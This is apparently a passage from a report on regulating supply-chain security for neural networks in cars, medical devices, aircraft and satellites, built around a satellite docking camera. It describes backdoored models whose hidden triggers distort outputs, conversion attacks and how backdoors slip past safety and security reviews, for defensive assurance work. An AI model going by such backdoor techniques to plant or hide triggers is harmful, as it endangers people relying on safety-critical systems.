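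Since September, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that an attacker is actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) gives the deadlines: an early warning within 24 hours of learning of it, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, the duty also covers products sold before the Act applied and products the manufacturer no longer supports. The duty applies only when there is reliable evidence that somebody has exploited the flaw. If a satellite's camera and rangefinder give conflicting readings in orbit, the operator may need weeks to tell an attack from a dirty lens, and the supplier might not have to report anything until then.

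The Act requires security updates to be delivered separately from new functions where technically feasible. This can be difficult with a retrained network, because the same file can remove a backdoor and change the camera's accuracy. If a product sold before December 2027 undergoes a "substantial modification" after that date, the whole product comes under the Act. A new network would count as one if it affected compliance or changed the intended purpose, so the supplier should record for each release why it does or doesn't count.

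The EU's Cyber Resilience Act only partly covers models that run on other people's computers. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* explains that, under the Commission's guidance, software a user only accesses remotely is not a product. A cloud function counts as part of a camera only if the camera's supplier designed it, or had it designed, and the camera can't do one of its jobs without it. A general image-analysis service from another company would not qualify.

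The first standard came out on 18 November 2026, and more than 30 are in preparation, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*. This first standard sets general principles for many kinds of product, so suppliers will have to wait for more specific ones.

### Cars

Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker needs a management system for cyber risks, which an approval authority certifies for up to three years. It then needs a risk assessment, protective measures and test results for each type of car. It must also show how it manages risks from its suppliers. The regulation's list of threats includes parts engineered to enable an attack, which fits a tampered camera. But the list doesn't mention weights or training data, so a carmaker could get approval without testing any model for triggers.

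ISO/PAS 8800 covers training and calls for evidence about the datasets, the training process and the trained network's weaknesses, along with an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. It addresses accidental failures, meaning design errors, random hardware faults and outputs that aren't good enough. A companion standard, ISO/SAE 21434, covers attacks, but it was written for vehicle electronics in general and has no specific tests for neural networks.

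The United States doesn't apply Regulation 155. Carmakers there certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the connected-vehicle rule concerns who supplied the technology.

### Medical devices and aircraft

Section 524B applies to a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. The maker's application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) must include a plan for handling vulnerabilities, evidence of the processes that keep the device secure, and a list of its commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf software. The law doesn't mention trained models, but in draft guidance of January 2025 the FDA asked makers of AI-enabled devices to describe the model and its data, and to consider data poisoning. Guidance isn't binding, but the FDA is likely to question a maker that ignores it.

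The FDA can also approve future changes to a model in advance. The maker specifies what may change and how it will test each new version, and a version within those limits needs no new application. If the agreed tests measure only accuracy, a backdoored update could pass through the FDA-approved procedure.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone furthest in addressing machine-learning models. In its 2024 concept paper, EASA asks for "learning assurance", a documented process for choosing data, training a model and verifying it. EASA treats the trained model and the version that runs on the aircraft as separate things to verify, and conversion attacks exploit the difference between them. Applicants should also identify security threats specific to machine learning and show that their defences work. EASA's November 2025 proposal builds on the concept paper and covers systems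 that assist people or work alongside them. Applicants still have to agree with EASA on what evidence it will accept for a particular aircraft.

### Satellites

*NATO's Mission-Critical Space Capabilities Under Threat* (Vollmer, 2021) found no international law or regulation that governed cybersecurity in the supply chain for space systems. Regulation has improved since then, mostly for ground systems. The EU's NIS2 directive of 2022 requires many ground-station operators to manage supply-chain risks and report serious incidents. The EU Space Act, which the European Commission proposed in June 2025, would extend security duties to spacecraft, including those of foreign operators that sell services in the EU.

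American rules depend more on the customer. Under Space Policy Directive 5, from 2020, operators should use trusted suppliers and look for malicious equipment, but the directive only states principles, and nobody can enforce it directly against a private company. NASA requires its own missions to protect the command link, and national-security satellites have a separate, stricter policy. A commercial operator with no government customer has few binding obligations on the security of supplied parts.

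These American and European rules don't specify how an operator should examine a model. The handbook from ECSS, which writes standards for European space projects, does. It covers the engineering and assurance of learned components, including "safety cages", which are simple checks around a network, such as the check that guards the docking approach. Deng and colleagues note that it doesn't yet cover large language models, although several have already run in orbit. The handbook is advisory, so a buyer who wants its methods has to write them into the contract.

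### Between accidents and attacks

Safety standards were developed in response to accidents. Engineers estimate how often each part fails and add backups until the combined failure rate is low enough. Suppose the docking camera and the rangefinder each give a dangerously wrong distance on 1 approach in 10,000. If their failures are independent, both will be wrong on 1 approach in 100 million.

That calculation may not hold against an attacker. If one subcontractor supplied a tampered part to both instruments, the subcontractor could make them fail together at the worst moment. The probability of a joint failure would then be the chance that the subcontractor decides to cause one, which failure data can't help estimate.

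Security standards are written with attackers in mind, but they focus mostly on code, passwords, network connections and updates. A backdoored neural network can have sound code and a valid signature, and an attacker can activate it without a network connection by placing the trigger in the camera's view.

| Finding about the camera | Safety review | Security review |
|---|---|---|
| The network is accurate on clean images | Accepts this as evidence of performance | Usually leaves accuracy to others |
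| The file is signed and unchanged | Confirms that this is the version the team tested | Confirms that nobody altered it after signing |
| A trigger lengthens the distance by 10% | Never sees it, because no test image contains the trigger | Finds no faulty code or stolen key |

The safety standard IEC 61508 calls for engineers to analyse security threats where malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and refers them to other standards for guidance. As a result, the safety and security teams can each expect the other to have tested the model.

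A builder can close much of the gap with one change to the hazard analysis. For each supplied model that can cause harm, the safety team sets the probability of a wrong output to 1, assumes the error comes at the worst moment and in the worst direction, and checks whether the system stays safe. The team doesn't need to estimate an attacker's intentions. This test is too strict for a cloud filter, but for a part that controls braking, it shows whether the design depends on trusting the supplier.

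### Judging parts by country of origin

Some governments exclude suppliers instead of testing their products. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security did this for cars in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025). The rule covers the hardware and software that connect a passenger car to outside networks, and the software for automated driving. It bars suppliers that China or Russia owns, controls or has jurisdiction over. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Issues Final Rule to Address Connected Vehicle National Security Concerns* notes that one of the rule's four prohibitions stops carmakers with such ties from selling connected cars, no matter who made the parts. Vehicles over 10,000 pounds are exempt.

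Carmakers file declarations about their supply chains and keep supporting records, but they don't have to test a model or disclose its training. JD Supra's *BIS Restricts Import and Sales of Automotive Tech* quotes the definition of covered software, which excludes firmware and open-source software. It also excludes subcomponents from before 17 March 2026, unless a barred company has altered them since. A neural network in the firmware of a car's camera could therefore fall outside the rule. The definition doesn't make clear whether downloadable weights count as open-source software.

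The rule can apply even to a product whose software is written in the United States. Ford writes the software for its Lincoln Nautilus there but installs it in China, so it needs permission to keep importing the car. Ma (2026) reports this in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times that cites Reuters. The newspaper has an obvious interest in emphasising the rule's drawbacks, but AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) also describes companies "scrambling" for authorisation.

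Congress may go further. In early December, lawmakers from both parties agreed on a bill that would ban vehicles and connected technology tied to China and other adversaries, with prohibitions phased in from January 2027 (Vimal, 2026, *US lawmakers agree to ban vehicles tied to China and foreign adversaries*). Legislation proposed by July contained ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China (Yu, 2026, *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties*). In the EU, the Cyber Resilience Act lets member states decide whether to restrict suppliers for non-technical reasons.

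On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, made a similar case about Chinese open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Their report for the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's China committee compares these models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Another House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, but small carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The chairmen want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure, as Smalley reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026).

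The argument for exclusion is strongest where a supplier keeps access to the product. An honest Chinese company could still receive an order from its government later, since China's intelligence law obliges organisations to assist. Inspecting a connected car can't reveal what future updates will contain. The Commerce Department also pointed to how much data cars collect and how attackers could get in through their connections, according to Covington's *Commerce Department Publishes Final Rule to Secure Connected Vehicle Supply Chain* (2025). The chairmen are right that ordinary evaluations may miss harmful behaviour in a model, as research on backdoors has shown.

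A model's origin is hard to establish, though. The House Homeland Security Committee acknowledges that people can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products that don't disclose where it came from. Some of NVIDIA's Nemotron models started from the weights of Alibaba's Qwen. A ban on models "from China" would have to specify whether these American releases count and how much retraining would exempt them. Sellers can also lie about origin. The pagers that exploded in 2024, for example, carried a Taiwanese brand.

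A trusted country of origin doesn't make a part safe either. Attackers put malicious code into Ultralytics and LiteLLM without a Chinese supplier. The House investigation offers little direct evidence about safety-critical machines, since the three companies it examined used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. In its example of break-ins at South Korean banks, the attacker used a Chinese-made tool and a DeepSeek model, so American buyers could face the same attack even if they avoided every Chinese model.

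Supporters of inspection argue that it examines the part itself, while a label only describes its seller. A rough calculation shows how far this goes. Suppose 1 model in 1,000 from ordinary suppliers has a backdoor, against 1 in 100 from a distrusted country, and the detector has the same rates as before, 90% detection and 5% false alarms. The chance that a model from the distrusted country has a backdoor after passing the test is

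0.1 × 0.01/(0.1 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.99)

or about 1 in 940. This is close to the risk of an untested model from an ordinary supplier. With these invented rates, inspection makes up for a tenfold difference in suspicion. It wouldn't make up for a hundredfold one, and it achieves almost nothing against a supplier that built its model to pass the test.

It makes sense to exclude a part because of its origin when the supplier can update it, receive its data or command it by radio. For a fixed file that the buyer holds, tests and installs alone, it is better to treat origin as a reason for more checks. The chairmen's report is compatible with this approach, because its 12 recommendations also include an AI bill of materials and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. A docking camera for a military customer will probably have to meet an exclusion rule regardless of its assessor's view.

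### An assurance argument for the docking camera

An assurance argument sets out a claim about a system, the evidence for it and the assumptions that connect the two. For the docking camera, it would be a mistake to claim that the model has no backdoor, because nobody can demonstrate that. The builder can defend a claim about the satellite:

*No distance that the camera reports, whether because of a fault or an attack, can make the satellite touch its target at more than 0.05 metres per second.*

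The limit is only an example, and the claim doesn't guarantee that docking will succeed. The table covers the case where every check gave a good result.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption left untested |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer knows which models the camera contains | The supplier's declaration and a firmware search agree | No small network escaped the search |
| The model came from the declared files | Hashes, signatures and build records match | The supplier's data and training computers were clean |
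| The model has no backdoor of a kind the tests can find | Weight analysis and trigger search raised no alarm | The tests work on distance networks, and no attacker prepared for them |
| Conversion did not change the model's behaviour | The final file agreed with the original on 10,000 images | They also agree on images with a trigger |
| The chip runs the model correctly | Its results matched those from another maker's chip | It behaves the same way when a trigger appears |
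| The camera can send the satellite nothing but numbers | The builder wrote the driver and controls the only cable | The driver has no exploitable flaw |
| Only approved models can replace this one | The camera rejected unsigned and outdated files | Nobody has stolen or misused both signing keys |
| A false distance cannot cause a collision | The satellite stopped in time in every bench test with false distances | The rangefinder works in orbit, and no attacker controls it too |

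The last row matters most because the safety check should still stop the satellite even if one of the first five supporting claims is wrong and the camera reports a false distance. The rows on the driver and updates also matter because an attacker who got past the driver might reach the thrusters or the safety check itself, and the bench tests would then no longer apply to the satellite in orbit.

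The last assumption therefore needs the most checking. The builder should trace the rangefinder's chips, software and subcontractors as carefully as the camera's, and look for any that the two have in common. Bench tests also use a thruster of known strength, so the ground crew should measure the real braking force in orbit before the first approach.

The builder should list in the argument the changes that would reopen it. A new model release reopens the rows on origin, backdoors and conversion, because their evidence applies to one particular file. A new batch of chips reopens the row on the chip. If the rangefinder's maker starts buying parts from the camera's supplier, the builder must withdraw the main claim until someone has examined the shared part.
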